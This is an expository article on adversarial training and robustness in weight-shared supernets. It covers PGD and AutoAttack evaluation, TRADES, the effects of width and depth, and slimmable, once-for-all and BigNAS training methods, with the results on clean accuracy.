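# Adversarial robustness in weight-shared networks that run at many widths and depths

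## Adversarial training, network size, and what it means to inherit robustness

A supernet is a trained neural network from which engineers can extract many smaller sub-networks, each using part of the same weights. A firm that needs an image classifier for phones, cameras and servers can train one supernet and put a sub-network of a different size on each device. A sub-network can have fewer channels in every layer, fewer layers, or both. The fraction of channels it keeps is its width factor, and the number of layers it keeps is its depth.

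Adversarial training is a separate, slightly older technique that makes a classifier more resistant to images altered on purpose to fool it. Researchers developed it on networks of one fixed size. Whether the smaller networks inside an adversarially trained supernet also resist attack depends a good deal on how strong the attack is and what those networks are compared with.

### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

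An adversarial example is an input with a small, carefully chosen change that makes a network misclassify it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual example of a network that correctly labels a photograph as a panda, then mislabels a second photograph that looks identical to a human. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which also reported that the same altered images often cause errors in networks with a different number of layers or different training data.

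Most studies of small colour images let the attacker change each pixel value by at most a limit ε of 8/255, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. On the more familiar scale of 0 to 255, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Although each change is small, the attacker may change every value in the image at once, each in whichever direction does the most damage.

Finding the most damaging combination is a search problem. The usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. One step of it is

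$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss (a measure of the network's error), α the step size and S the set of allowed changes. The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. The attack moves every value by α in that direction. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has strayed further than ε from where it began. PGD-20 means twenty such steps, normally from a random starting point inside the limit. The share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after a stated attack is its robust accuracy; the share it gets right on unaltered images is its clean accuracy.

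### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. For each batch, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, replaces the clean images with the attacked ones, and updates the weights to lower the loss on them.

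With ten attack steps, each weight update in adversarial training takes about eleven forward and backward passes, where ordinary training takes one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes the earliest attempts to train on adversarial examples as impractical for a similar reason. Faster hardware has reduced the problem but not removed it. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that one adversarial training run of a wide network took 32 GPU hours on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. A version half as wide took 20 hours, and one a tenth as wide took 12. Training all three sizes separately therefore takes 64 GPU hours before any tuning, which is the practical case for a robust supernet.

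The main alternative to the plain min-max objective is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the error under attack into natural error, where the network is already wrong about the clean image, and boundary error, where it is right about the clean image but an allowed change flips its answer. The two can differ greatly, as in their toy example, where inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1 and the correct label switches every ε. A classifier that follows each switch makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but every input is within reach of a switch, so an attack always succeeds. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, so it has the lower error under attack.

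TRADES therefore charges for the two parts separately. In the form for many classes, which *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) sets out, the objective for a labelled image amounts to

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(x') \,\|\, p_\theta(x)\right)\right]$$

Here p is the network's list of class probabilities, x′ ranges over the allowed alterations of x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The penalty ignores the correct label. It only asks whether the output moved. The robustness weight β sets the price of movement, and as it grows without limit the toy problem's solution slides towards the classifier that always gives the same answer. (Notation varies confusingly: Zhang and colleagues write the weight as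 1/λ, while Wu and colleagues write it as λ.)

### Why a PGD figure is an upper estimate

A network is robust on an image only if no allowed change to the image makes the network misclassify it. An attack tries only some of those changes and can miss one that would work, so measured robust accuracy can be higher than the true value but never lower. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network, trained by Mądry and colleagues, scored 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

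Extra steps don't cure every weakness of PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to two habits, a fixed step size and the use of cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss. The trouble with cross-entropy is easiest to see in its gradient:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x,y) = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

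The z terms are the network's raw class scores, and the p terms are the probabilities it derives from them. If the network is extremely confident in the right answer, p is nearly 1 for the correct class and nearly 0 for the others, so the gradient vanishes and the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Dividing its class scores by a constant changed none of its decisions, but PGD then gave a much lower and more accurate figure for its robustness.

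Their remedy was a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, together with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. On average over the models they tested, the loss mattered more. Starting from their strongest version of ordinary PGD, replacing cross-entropy with the new loss lowered average robust accuracy from 54.84% to 50.47%. Adding adaptive steps while keeping cross-entropy lowered it only to 54.00%.

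Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from these parts. It runs the adaptive PGD once with cross-entropy and once with the new loss aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. It adds FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and Square Attack, a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it produced a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten points. They proposed it as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defences, lists the best known accuracy of each defence beside the AutoAttack figure, in case someone has found a better attack.

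In *Robust Distillation via Untargeted and Targeted Intermediate Adversarial Samples*, Dong, Koniusz and colleagues tested a MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, that they had distilled on CIFAR-10 by training it to match a larger robust network's outputs on clean and attacked images. It scored 53.94% under PGD-20 and 51.28% under AutoAttack, a gap of 2.7 points. Five rival distillation methods had gaps of between 2.7 and 4.0 points. This range gives a rough first guess at how much to subtract when a study of similar networks reports only PGD-20, but subtracting a constant won't correct a ranking. Two of the rival methods scored 52.30% and 51.91% under PGD-20 but 48.34% and 48.40% under AutoAttack, which reversed their order, so a half-point advantage on PGD alone is weak evidence that one method is more robust than another.

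To test a sub-network's robustness, the evaluator must compute adversarial images against that sub-network. Reusing images computed against the full supernet would be quicker, but adversarial examples, found in 2013 to transfer between networks, do so imperfectly. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with PGD-7, its accuracy was 50.0% on images computed against the network itself and 64.2% on images computed against an independently trained copy. Images computed against the supernet would presumably transfer better than those from an independent copy, because sub-networks share the supernet's weights, but they still shouldn't replace a direct attack.

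### Why small networks are hard to make robust

A small network is at a disadvantage in adversarial training even when it doesn't share weights with other networks. Mądry and colleagues explain this geometrically. A robust network must put every image within ε of a training image on the same side of its decision boundary as that training image, so the boundary has to separate boxes rather than just points. This boundary has to bend more, so the network needs more capacity.

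They tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a network that began with 2 and 4 filters in its two convolutional layers and doubled in size at each round. The small networks classified digits accurately when trained on clean images, but under PGD training they gave the same answer for every image. This is the same behavior as the always-"positive" classifier in the toy example. A constant output doesn't change when the input is perturbed, so a network too small to represent the bent boundary may settle on one.

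Adversarially trained networks small enough for phones are moderately less accurate and less robust on CIFAR-10 than larger ones. In *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, Huang, Chen and colleagues trained two networks separately with plain adversarial training. The mid-sized ResNet-18 reached 82.95% clean accuracy and 47.69% under AutoAttack, while MobileNetV2 reached 77.54% and 44.56%. With TRADES, Dong and colleagues obtained 52.55% under AutoAttack for the large WideResNet-34, 48.90% for ResNet-18 and 47.15% for MobileNetV2. These networks differ in design as well as size, so the figures can't isolate the effect of width.

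Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of width by training WideResNet-34, a 34-layer network with an adjustable number of channels, at widening factors of 1, 5 and 10. They also measured what they named perturbation stability, the share of images on which the network keeps its answer under attack, whether that answer is right or wrong. Robust accuracy does not show this share separately, because it counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly when clean and keeps that answer under attack. The table gives their TRADES results on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20, first with the customary robustness weight of 6 and then with the weight that gave each width its best robust accuracy.

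| Widening factor | Robustness weight | Clean accuracy (%) | Perturbation stability (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78 | 71.92 | 48.01 |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59 | 72.00 | 55.61 |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21 | 72.04 | 56.43 |

At a fixed penalty weight, the wider network is more accurate on clean images and less stable under attack. Between width factors 1 and 5, the gain in accuracy is much larger than the loss in stability, and robust accuracy rises by more than six points. Between 5 and 10, the two roughly cancel, and the widest network pulls ahead only with a heavier penalty. In these TRADES runs, stability is about 72% at the best weight for each width. This pattern did not recur when Wu and colleagues strengthened plain adversarial training in the same way. Stability at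 the best setting then fell from 70% for the narrowest network to 66% for the widest.

Their theoretical explanation concerns how steeply the loss can change as the input changes. For a fully connected network with m units per layer and H layers, they show that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most on the order of √(mH), which allows larger gradients in wider networks. This upper bound doesn't prove that wider networks actually have larger gradients. Their measurements are better evidence, because input gradients were generally larger in the wider networks during training runs on CIFAR-10.

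This looks like a problem for supernets, because one training run would normally apply the same robustness weight to every width, and the best weight differs between widths. The table's source allows a rough estimate of the lost accuracy. If all three networks had used a weight of 12, robust accuracy would have been 47.87%, 55.61% and 55.98%, at most half a point below what each achieved with its own weight. The narrowest network would have lost 1.5 points of clean accuracy compared with its best setting. The conflict is sharper under plain adversarial training, where no single setting that Wu and colleagues tried came within 1.5 points of the best for all three widths. These were separate networks, so the results leave out any interference between widths that share weights, but they suggest that a common TRADES weight lowers accuracy only modestly.

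### Where the channels go

The number of channels matters less for robustness than which stage they are in. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, varied the width of one stage at a time in WideResNet-34 with widening factor 10, whose blocks form three successive stages. They used plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and tested with PGD-20. Narrowing either of the two early stages reduced robustness until that stage's widening factor reached 4, and narrowing it further had little effect. Narrowing the last stage to a factor of 4 raised robust accuracy from about 52% to about 54% and left the network with 17 million parameters.

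Depth behaved similarly. They trained all 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage, and the five most robust networks all had one or three blocks in the last stage. The standard network, with five blocks in each stage, came 45th. The most robust network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks and half as many parameters as the standard one. Shrinking the last stage helped only up to a point. Removing it lowered robustness by about two points compared with the standard network, and narrowing it to a width factor of 2 also reduced robustness.

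Huang and colleagues checked the finding by running AutoAttack on a version of the favoured shape scaled up to 68 million parameters and on a conventional network of nearly the same size. With plain adversarial training, the favoured shape's advantage was 2.3 points under PGD-20 but only 0.9 under AutoAttack. With TRADES, it was 1.6 points under both. The advantage is therefore real on CIFAR-10, but PGD-20 overestimated it for plain adversarial training.

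Applying a single width factor to a whole supernet narrows the early stages by the same proportion as the last one, which is the wrong way to save parameters if robustness is the aim. A supernet that allows a different width in each stage contains sub-networks with better shapes, but a search still has to find them. Shape also affects whether a comparison with a baseline is fair. Among the 125 networks, those with around 20 million parameters differed by as much as six points of robust accuracy, so a baseline with the same parameter count as a sub-network but a different shape could be six points better or worse for reasons unrelated to weight sharing.

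### Three meanings of inheriting robustness

In work on distillation, Huang, Chen and colleagues say that a small student network "inherits" a teacher's accuracy and robustness by imitating its outputs, without receiving its weights. A sub-network, by contrast, runs on the supernet's own weights. Whether it also inherits robustness depends on what it is compared with, and studies use at least three comparisons.

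Some studies compare the robustness of a sub-network with that of the full supernet. This comparison helps a user decide which sub-network to put on a phone, because it gives the total loss from choosing the smaller one. But a smaller network would usually be less robust even without weight sharing. Wu and colleagues found a difference of 8.4 points between networks with widening factors 10 and 1 that shared no weights.

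Others compare the same sub-network under two ways of training the supernet. This keeps size and shape fixed, so it isolates the effect of the new training method relative to the old one, but it can't show whether either method is good in absolute terms.

The remaining comparison is with a dedicated network, which has the same size and shape but is trained separately and shares no weights. Only this comparison measures how much weight sharing reduces robustness. The example below illustrates this with invented figures for two cases that differ in a single row.

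| Robust accuracy (%), invented figures | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Full supernet | 54 | 54 |
| Half-width sub-network, new training method | 49 | 49 |
| Half-width sub-network, old training method | 45 | 45 |
| Dedicated half-width network | 52 | 48 |

In both cases the sub-network is five points below the full supernet and four points above what the old method gave, so those two differences don't distinguish the cases. In Case A, the sub-network is three points worse than a half-width network trained separately, so sharing accounts for three of the five points lost relative to the full supernet, and size for the other two. In Case B, the sub-network is one point better than the separately trained network, so the smaller size loses six points and sharing recovers one.

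The dedicated network has to be a fair baseline, and it's easy to choose a weak one. The training method alone can change a small network's robust accuracy by several points. Dong and colleagues trained a MobileNetV2 by itself with TRADES, and it scored 47.15% under AutoAttack. When they distilled the same architecture from a large teacher, it scored 51.28%. Neither network shared weights. If a supernet's training includes distillation and its dedicated baseline is trained only with TRADES, the sub-network could score four points higher, and distillation might account for the entire difference.

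Copying a baseline from another paper is risky too. Huang, Chen and colleagues also trained MobileNetV2 with TRADES on CIFAR-10 at the same ε, but their AutoAttack accuracy was 45.67%, a point and a half below that of Dong and colleagues. Results also vary between repeated runs in one laboratory. Over three repeats, the robust accuracies in Wu and colleagues' width study usually varied by a few tenths of a point, and by 0.8 points in the worst case. If each network is trained only once, a drop in robust accuracy from weight sharing that is smaller than this variation can't be distinguished from zero.

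### What happens to a sub-network before the test

The comparison with a dedicated network also means different things depending on how much training the sub-network itself has had.

If only the full network is trained, a smaller network cut out of it has never been trained to work without the missing channels or layers. If the smaller network does badly when used without further training, that may be the reason, so the result isn't evidence that one set of weights can't work at both sizes.

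In joint training, the training program runs the smaller networks as well as the full one and updates the shared weights for all of them. The gap between a jointly trained sub-network and a network of the same size trained on its own comes closest to measuring the effect of sharing, because what remains is mostly the compromise between sizes. Adversarial training makes that compromise harder than usual, since the most damaging alterations of a given image differ from width to width and, according to Wu and colleagues, so does the robustness weight that works best.

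A developer can also extract the sub-network and fine-tune it separately. Fine-tuning from a good supernet may take much less computation than training from scratch. But the weights are then no longer shared, so each device size needs its own stored copy and its own extra training run, which in adversarial training means more rounds of PGD. High robust accuracy after fine-tuning is also weak evidence that the supernet contained a robust sub-network, because the extra training may have supplied the robustness. Checking this requires testing the same sub-network before and after fine-tuning.

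## 2018–2020: Training one set of weights to serve many networks

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers worked out how to train one set of weights that sub-networks of many sizes could use without fine-tuning. They introduced slimmable networks in 2018, and universally slimmable and once-for-all networks in 2019. They did not train against attacks in any of these three papers, so all the accuracies they report are clean accuracies. Their results show how much clean accuracy is lost by sharing weights, and researchers later used their training methods to build robust supernets.

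### Slimmable networks

The original motive for sharing weights between networks was that phones differ widely in speed. In *Slimmable Neural Networks*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) report running times for one compact image classifier ranging from 24 milliseconds on a OnePlus 6 to 1,507 on an ASUS ZenFone 2. A developer who trained a separate network for each class of phone would have to test, store and ship all of them. A slimmable network is instead a single network that can run at a few preset width factors, usually 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

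At width factor 0.5, each layer computes only the first half of its channels, and the next layer takes only those as input. A 3×3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels has one 3×3 filter for each pair of input and output channels, so it has 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights. At width factor 0.5 it uses 32 × 32 × 9 = 9,216 of them, a quarter of the total, because the input and output channels are both halved. At 0.25 it uses 2,304. Every weight in a narrow sub-network also belongs to all the wider ones.

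One training step goes as follows:

1. The training program takes a batch of images and clears the old gradients.
2. It runs the sub-network at the first width, computes the loss against the correct labels, and stores the gradient.
3. It does the same at each remaining width, adding each gradient to the stored total.
4. It updates the shared weights once, using the total.

This is equivalent to minimizing the plain sum of the losses at all widths. In the example layer, the 2,304 innermost weights receive gradients from all four widths, while the 16,128 outermost weights receive them only from the full network. Training the other three widths therefore also changes every weight that the narrowest sub-network uses.

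Training a slimmable network with four fixed widths doesn't save much computation over training four dedicated networks. MobileNet v1, an early compact network for phones, uses 569 million multiply-adds per image at full width, and 317, 150 and 41 million at the smaller widths. (A multiply-add is one multiplication and one addition, the usual unit for measuring a network's computation.) Each slimmable training step runs all four widths, which is the same work as one step for each of the four dedicated networks. The developer does save on storage and upkeep.

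### Why shared normalization statistics fail

When Yu and colleagues trained the obvious version of this scheme on ImageNet, a dataset of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the training error fell normally but test accuracy was about 0.1%, no better than guessing.

They traced the failure to batch normalization, a layer that rescales each channel to keep training stable:

$$y' = \gamma \, \frac{y-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

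Here y is the channel's value, μ and σ² are its mean and variance, γ and β are a learned scale and shift, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch. The layer also keeps running averages of both, which it uses at test time.

An output channel is a sum over input channels, so its mean and variance depend on the number of inputs. As an invented example, suppose each input channel independently adds 0.1 on average, with a variance of 0.04. With 64 inputs, the output has a mean of 6.4 and a variance of 2.56. With 32, it has a mean of 3.2 and a variance of 1.28. If both widths update the same running averages equally often, the averages settle near 4.8 and 1.92, which are wrong for both. At test time, the full network's normalized outputs are then about 1.15 too high, on a scale where the standard deviation should be about 1,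 and the half-width network's are about 1.15 too low. The next layer receives inputs unlike those it had in training, and the error builds up from layer to layer. The problem doesn't appear during training, because each width then uses its own batch statistics.

The repair is switchable batch normalization, which gives each width its own μ, σ², γ and β while the convolution weights stay shared. It's cheap. After training, the four numbers for each channel merge into two, so the example layer needs 320 numbers for all four widths, next to 36,864 weights. With this change the slimmable networks reached normal accuracy, which is good evidence for the diagnosis. The separate statistics do most of the work: when Yu and colleagues kept them but shared the scale and shift across widths, accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 points. (Clean and attacked images also differ in their statistics, which is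 why later work on robust supernets uses dual batch normalization.)

They also tried training a small network first, freezing it, and then training only the extra channels of a larger one. MobileNet v2 at width factor 0.35 had 60.3% accuracy. Widening it to 0.5 in this way raised accuracy to 61.0%, whereas a dedicated network of that width reached 65.4%. The extra channels and the old ones feed into each other, so the old weights need to change too.

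### Any width, and the sandwich rule

A slimmable network works only at the widths it was trained for. In *Universally Slimmable Networks and Improved Training Techniques*, Yu and Huang (2019) took a network trained at four widths and tested it at widths in between. Accuracy was very low, even with recomputed normalization statistics. An ordinary MobileNet v1 with recomputed statistics also failed at small widths. Yu and Huang set out to train a network that could run at any width from a chosen minimum up to full width.

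Their reason for expecting this to work concerns one output value, a weighted sum over n input channels. If yᵏ is the sum over the first k of them, they argue that the error from leaving out the rest shrinks as k grows:

$$|y^n - y^{k+1}| \le |y^n - y^k|$$

Yu and Huang use an inequality to argue that a network that works at its narrowest and widest settings should also work in between. The inequality doesn't hold for all sums. For example, if the last two channels contribute +2 and −2, the error is 0 without either of them, 2 with only the first, and 0 with both. Because Yu and Huang give the inequality for a single layer and require that the network be "properly trained", it's better read as a motivation than a proof, and the claim has to be supported by experiments.

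Switchable normalization keeps separate statistics for each width, which becomes awkward with so many widths. A 64-channel layer that can shrink to 16 channels has 49 possible widths and would need 1,960 means and as many variances. Yu and Huang instead compute the statistics after training, with the weights fixed, by running some training images through the chosen sub-network. A sample of 1,000 images gave accuracies within 0.1 points of those from the whole training set.

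Training every width at every step isn't feasible, so the sandwich rule trains only the smallest width, the largest width and a couple of random ones at each step. In a test on MobileNet v1, with three widths trained per step and accuracy averaged over four test widths, three random widths gave 61.8% and the sandwich rule gave 63.6%. Most of the gain came from always training the smallest width. The smallest plus two random widths gave 63.3%, while the largest plus two random widths gave 61.3%, slightly worse than three random widths. The sandwich rule raised accuracy at width factor 0.25 from 44.1% to 53.4%, but it lowered accuracy at the middle widths, by nearly three points at width factor 0.5.

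Training the largest width at every step also makes in-place distillation possible. The largest network learns from the correct labels, and its output probabilities serve as the labels for all the smaller widths in the same step. Training already computes these probabilities, so using them as labels requires no extra computation to produce them. The program blocks gradients from the smaller networks' losses from flowing back through the largest network's predictions. Otherwise, training could lower those losses by making the predictions easier to copy rather than more accurate.

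The table lists clean accuracy on ImageNet for dedicated networks, Yu and colleagues' four-width slimmable networks, and Yu and Huang's universally slimmable networks.

| Architecture | Width factor | Dedicated (%) | Slimmable (%) | Universally slimmable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v1 | 1 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 71.8 |
| MobileNet v1 | 0.75 | 68.4 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| MobileNet v1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 64.8 | 64.2 |
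| MobileNet v1 | 0.25 | 49.8 | 53.1 | 55.7 |
| MobileNet v2 | 1 | 71.8 | 70.5 | 71.5 |
| MobileNet v2 | 0.75 | 69.8 | 68.9 | 69.7 |
| MobileNet v2 | 0.5 | 65.4 | 64.4 | 65.0 |
| MobileNet v2 | 0.35 | 60.3 | 59.7 | 62.2 |

Sharing weights appears to barely reduce accuracy here, and at the narrowest widths it appears to improve it. However, the figures for dedicated networks come from the papers that introduced the two architectures, and those papers used a different optimizer. When Yu and colleagues tested ShuffleNet, another compact network, the slimmable version appeared to lose 2.4 points at full width. But an ordinary ShuffleNet that they trained themselves scored 1.9 points below its published accuracy, so weight sharing could explain only the remaining half a point.

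The dedicated networks also had no teacher, so the 5.9-point gain at width factor 0.25 could come from distillation. Yu, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *BigNAS*, ran a more useful comparison. They extended the sandwich rule and in-place distillation to supernets whose sub-networks also differ in depth, kernel size and image size, then took four sub-networks and trained each architecture again from scratch. The smallest scored 76.5% when cut straight from the supernet and 75.3% when trained alone. Trained together with a single larger teacher that shared its weights, it scored 76.3%. Across all four sizes, the supernet's advantage was 1.2 to 1.6 points over the network trained alone and 0.2 to 0.5 over the one trained with a teacher. Most of the benefit therefore came with the teacher, and sharing weights with a trillion other sub-networks did no visible harm. (Simple distillation from a separate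 teacher didn't help at all, so the sharing may itself be part of what makes the teacher useful.)

Yu and Huang also trained a version of MobileNet v1 in which each layer can have its own width. For the same saving in computation, narrowing the last of its five stages lowered accuracy most and narrowing the first lowered it least. This is roughly the reverse of what Huang, Wang and colleagues found for adversarially trained WideResNets, where a narrower last stage raised robust accuracy. The architectures differ, but a developer who picks sub-networks by clean accuracy alone could easily pick shapes that are bad for robustness.

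### The once-for-all network

Cai, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *Once-for-All*, let much more than width vary. Their supernet is based on MobileNetV3, a later phone network, and has five units, each a sequence of similar layers. (Each "layer" is really a small block that widens its input, filters it and narrows it again.) A sub-network can differ from the full network in these ways:

- Each unit keeps its first 2, 3 or 4 layers.
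- Each layer has an expansion ratio of 3, 4 or 6, meaning that it has that many times more channels inside than at its ends.
- Each layer has filters of size 3×3, 5×5 or 7×7.
- The input image can have any of 25 sizes, from 128 to 224 pixels on a side.

Counting the architectures takes three steps. A layer has 3 expansion ratios and 3 filter sizes, so 9 settings. A unit with d layers has 9ᵈ settings, and since d can be 2, 3 or 4, a unit has 81 + 729 + 6,561 = 7,371 settings in all. The five units vary independently, which gives

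$$7{,}371^5 \approx 2.2 \times 10^{19}$$

architectures, before counting image sizes. All of them share 7.7 million parameters. No one could train or even test more than a vanishing fraction of these sub-networks, so nearly all of them have to work because others with the same weights do.

Cai and colleagues trained this supernet by progressive shrinking, which starts with the largest network and adds smaller sub-networks in stages. In *CompOFA*, Sahni, Varshini and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure on six V100 graphics processors and recorded the computing time for each stage.

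| Stage | Filter sizes | Layers per unit | Expansion ratios | Sub-networks per step | Epochs | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 7 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 180 | 172.5 |
| Filter size | 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 125 | 161.1 |
| Depth, first part | 3, 5, 7 | 3, 4 | 6 | 2 | 25 | 46.6 |
| Depth, second part | 3, 5, 7 | 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 2 | 125 | 231.2 |
| Width, first part | 3, 5, 7 | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 6 | 4 | 25 | 60.6 |
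| Width, second part | 3, 5, 7 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 6 | 4 | 125 | 306.3 |
| Total | | | | | 605 | 978.3 |

An epoch is one pass through the training images. Training the full network takes less than a fifth of the compute, and the rest is used to train the smaller ones. Larger sub-networks can still be randomly sampled at every stage, so that later stages don't undo their training.

The stages differ in how they share weights. For filter size, the centre of a 7×7 filter serves as the 5×5 filter, whose centre serves as the 3×3 filter. The same weights don't work well at different sizes, so each layer also learns small matrices, with 706 parameters in total, that convert the centre weights for each smaller size. For depth, a shorter unit always keeps its first layers, so each depth corresponds to a single choice of layers.

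To reduce width, a slimmable network always keeps the first channels in a fixed order. Cai and colleagues already have a trained full-width network at this point, so they can first sort its channels by importance, measured by the sum of the absolute values of each channel's weights. Sorting doesn't change what the full network computes, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match, but a narrower layer now starts with the most important channels.

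During the shrinking stages, the sub-networks learn from both the correct labels and the outputs of the largest network, which has already finished training. With in-place distillation, the largest network starts training at the same time as the sub-networks, so its early outputs are poor training targets.

### Choosing a sub-network for a device

After training, a developer must find a good sub-network for a particular phone. Cai and colleagues measured the accuracy of 16,000 random sub-networks on 10,000 images held back from the training set, then trained a small three-layer network to predict accuracy from a description of the architecture. Its typical error was 0.21 points. They estimated speed from a table of layer timings measured on the phone. An evolutionary search then repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates to find the most accurate architecture that runs within the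 time limit. Collecting the accuracy data took 40 GPU hours, but the developer only has to do it once. The predictor estimates only clean accuracy, and measuring robust accuracy for the same 16,000 sub-networks would require attacking each one.

On a Google Pixel 1 phone, the chosen sub-network had a clean accuracy of 76.0% at 58 milliseconds per image, compared with 75.2% for MobileNetV3-Large at the same speed. The paper reports that training the supernet took about 1,200 GPU hours, against 180 for one MobileNetV3-Large, so the supernet takes less compute than training a separate network for each device once there are about seven devices. Fine-tuning the chosen sub-network for 75 epochs raised its accuracy to 76.9%. The paper's headline figure of 80.0%, for a larger sub-network, also includes 75 epochs of fine-tuning, so it isn't the accuracy of the shared weights.

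Running a ten-step PGD attack in every training step would increase training from 1,200 GPU hours to roughly 13,000, which probably helps explain why the studies of robust supernets use small images.

### What naive sharing costs

The most informative experiment in Cai and colleagues' *Once-for-All* compares eight sub-networks from supernets trained with and without progressive shrinking. All eight were clearly more accurate with it. The sub-network with four layers per unit, expansion ratio 3 and 3×3 filters scored 74.8% with progressive shrinking and 71.5% without. Sub-networks chosen by search for the Pixel 1 scored 76.0% and 72.4%. The paper lists the same training compute for both supernets. Naively training many sub-networks together, without progressive shrinking, therefore lowered clean accuracy by between three and four points.

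Not all of this can be credited to the order of training, because progressive shrinking also provides a finished teacher and a sorted set of channels, and the ablation removes all of these together. Training in stages is also not the only remedy. In *BigNAS*, Yu and colleagues trained all sizes together from the first step and reported 76.5% accuracy at 242 million multiply-adds, close to the size of the Pixel 1 sub-network. Training collapsed until they changed how the weights were initialized. Large sub-networks also began to overfit while small ones were still learning, so they kept the learning rate from falling too low at the end and applied weight decay and dropout (two standard guards against overfitting) only to the largest network. This last restriction improved the small networks' accuracy by half a point.

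Annavajjala, Khare and colleagues (2024), in *DεpS*, got a weaker result for this approach when they trained it on the once-for-all architecture. It scored 74.0% at 230 million multiply-adds, against 77.2% for progressive shrinking, and took 1,778 GPU hours to train, against 1,256. They were testing their own rival method, and the *BigNAS* settings may not suit a different supernet. Their method starts including small sub-networks in training when the full network is about half trained. It matched progressive shrinking at 230 million multiply-adds, beat it by two points at 150 million, and took 700 GPU hours. Starting after a quarter of the training hurt the larger sub-networks, and starting after three quarters hurt the smaller ones because the weights had by then become too closely fitted to the full network.

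Another remedy is to have fewer sub-networks. Sahni and colleagues fixed the filter sizes and tied depth to width, so that each unit has two layers with expansion ratio 3, three layers with ratio 4, or four layers with ratio 6. Three options for each of five units give 3⁵ = 243 architectures. After training the full network, they could add all 243 to the training at once without worsening the trade-off between accuracy and speed, and training time fell from 978 to 493 GPU hours. Adding all the sub-networks at once didn't work with the original 10¹⁹ architectures.

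### Interference between sub-networks

The usual name for the underlying problem is interference: training one sub-network changes weights that another depends on. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two sub-networks' losses with respect to their shared weights. If the training program takes a small step of size η along their sum, the first sub-network's loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_1 \approx -\eta\left(\lVert g_1\rVert^2 + g_1 \cdot g_2\right)$$

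When the gradients point in similar directions, the second term is positive and each sub-network's gradient also improves the other. When they point in opposing directions, the second term is negative, and the first sub-network gets worse if g₂ is large enough.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Interference in Neural Architecture Search*, measured how closely the gradients of different sub-networks align. They trained a supernet for language modelling, froze it, and fed the same batch of sentences to sub-networks that shared a first layer but differed in the second. They then compared the gradients on the shared layer by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was 0.50 for one pair, in which the second layer was an attention layer in one sub-network and a feed-forward layer in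 the other. Similarity fell further as more layers differed. Because 0.50 is positive, by the formula above a step for one of these sub-networks would also help the other, though less than a step of its own. These sub-networks used different kinds of layer, which probably makes their gradients conflict more than those of two widths of the same layer would.

For the once-for-all architecture, Annavajjala and colleagues compared the full network's gradient with the summed gradient after smaller sub-networks were added to training. The two gradients differed in direction, and the summed gradient was about ten times larger in the early layers. The full network lost about two points of accuracy as soon as the sub-networks were added. Starting the sub-networks at a very low learning rate and raising it gradually prevented the drop.

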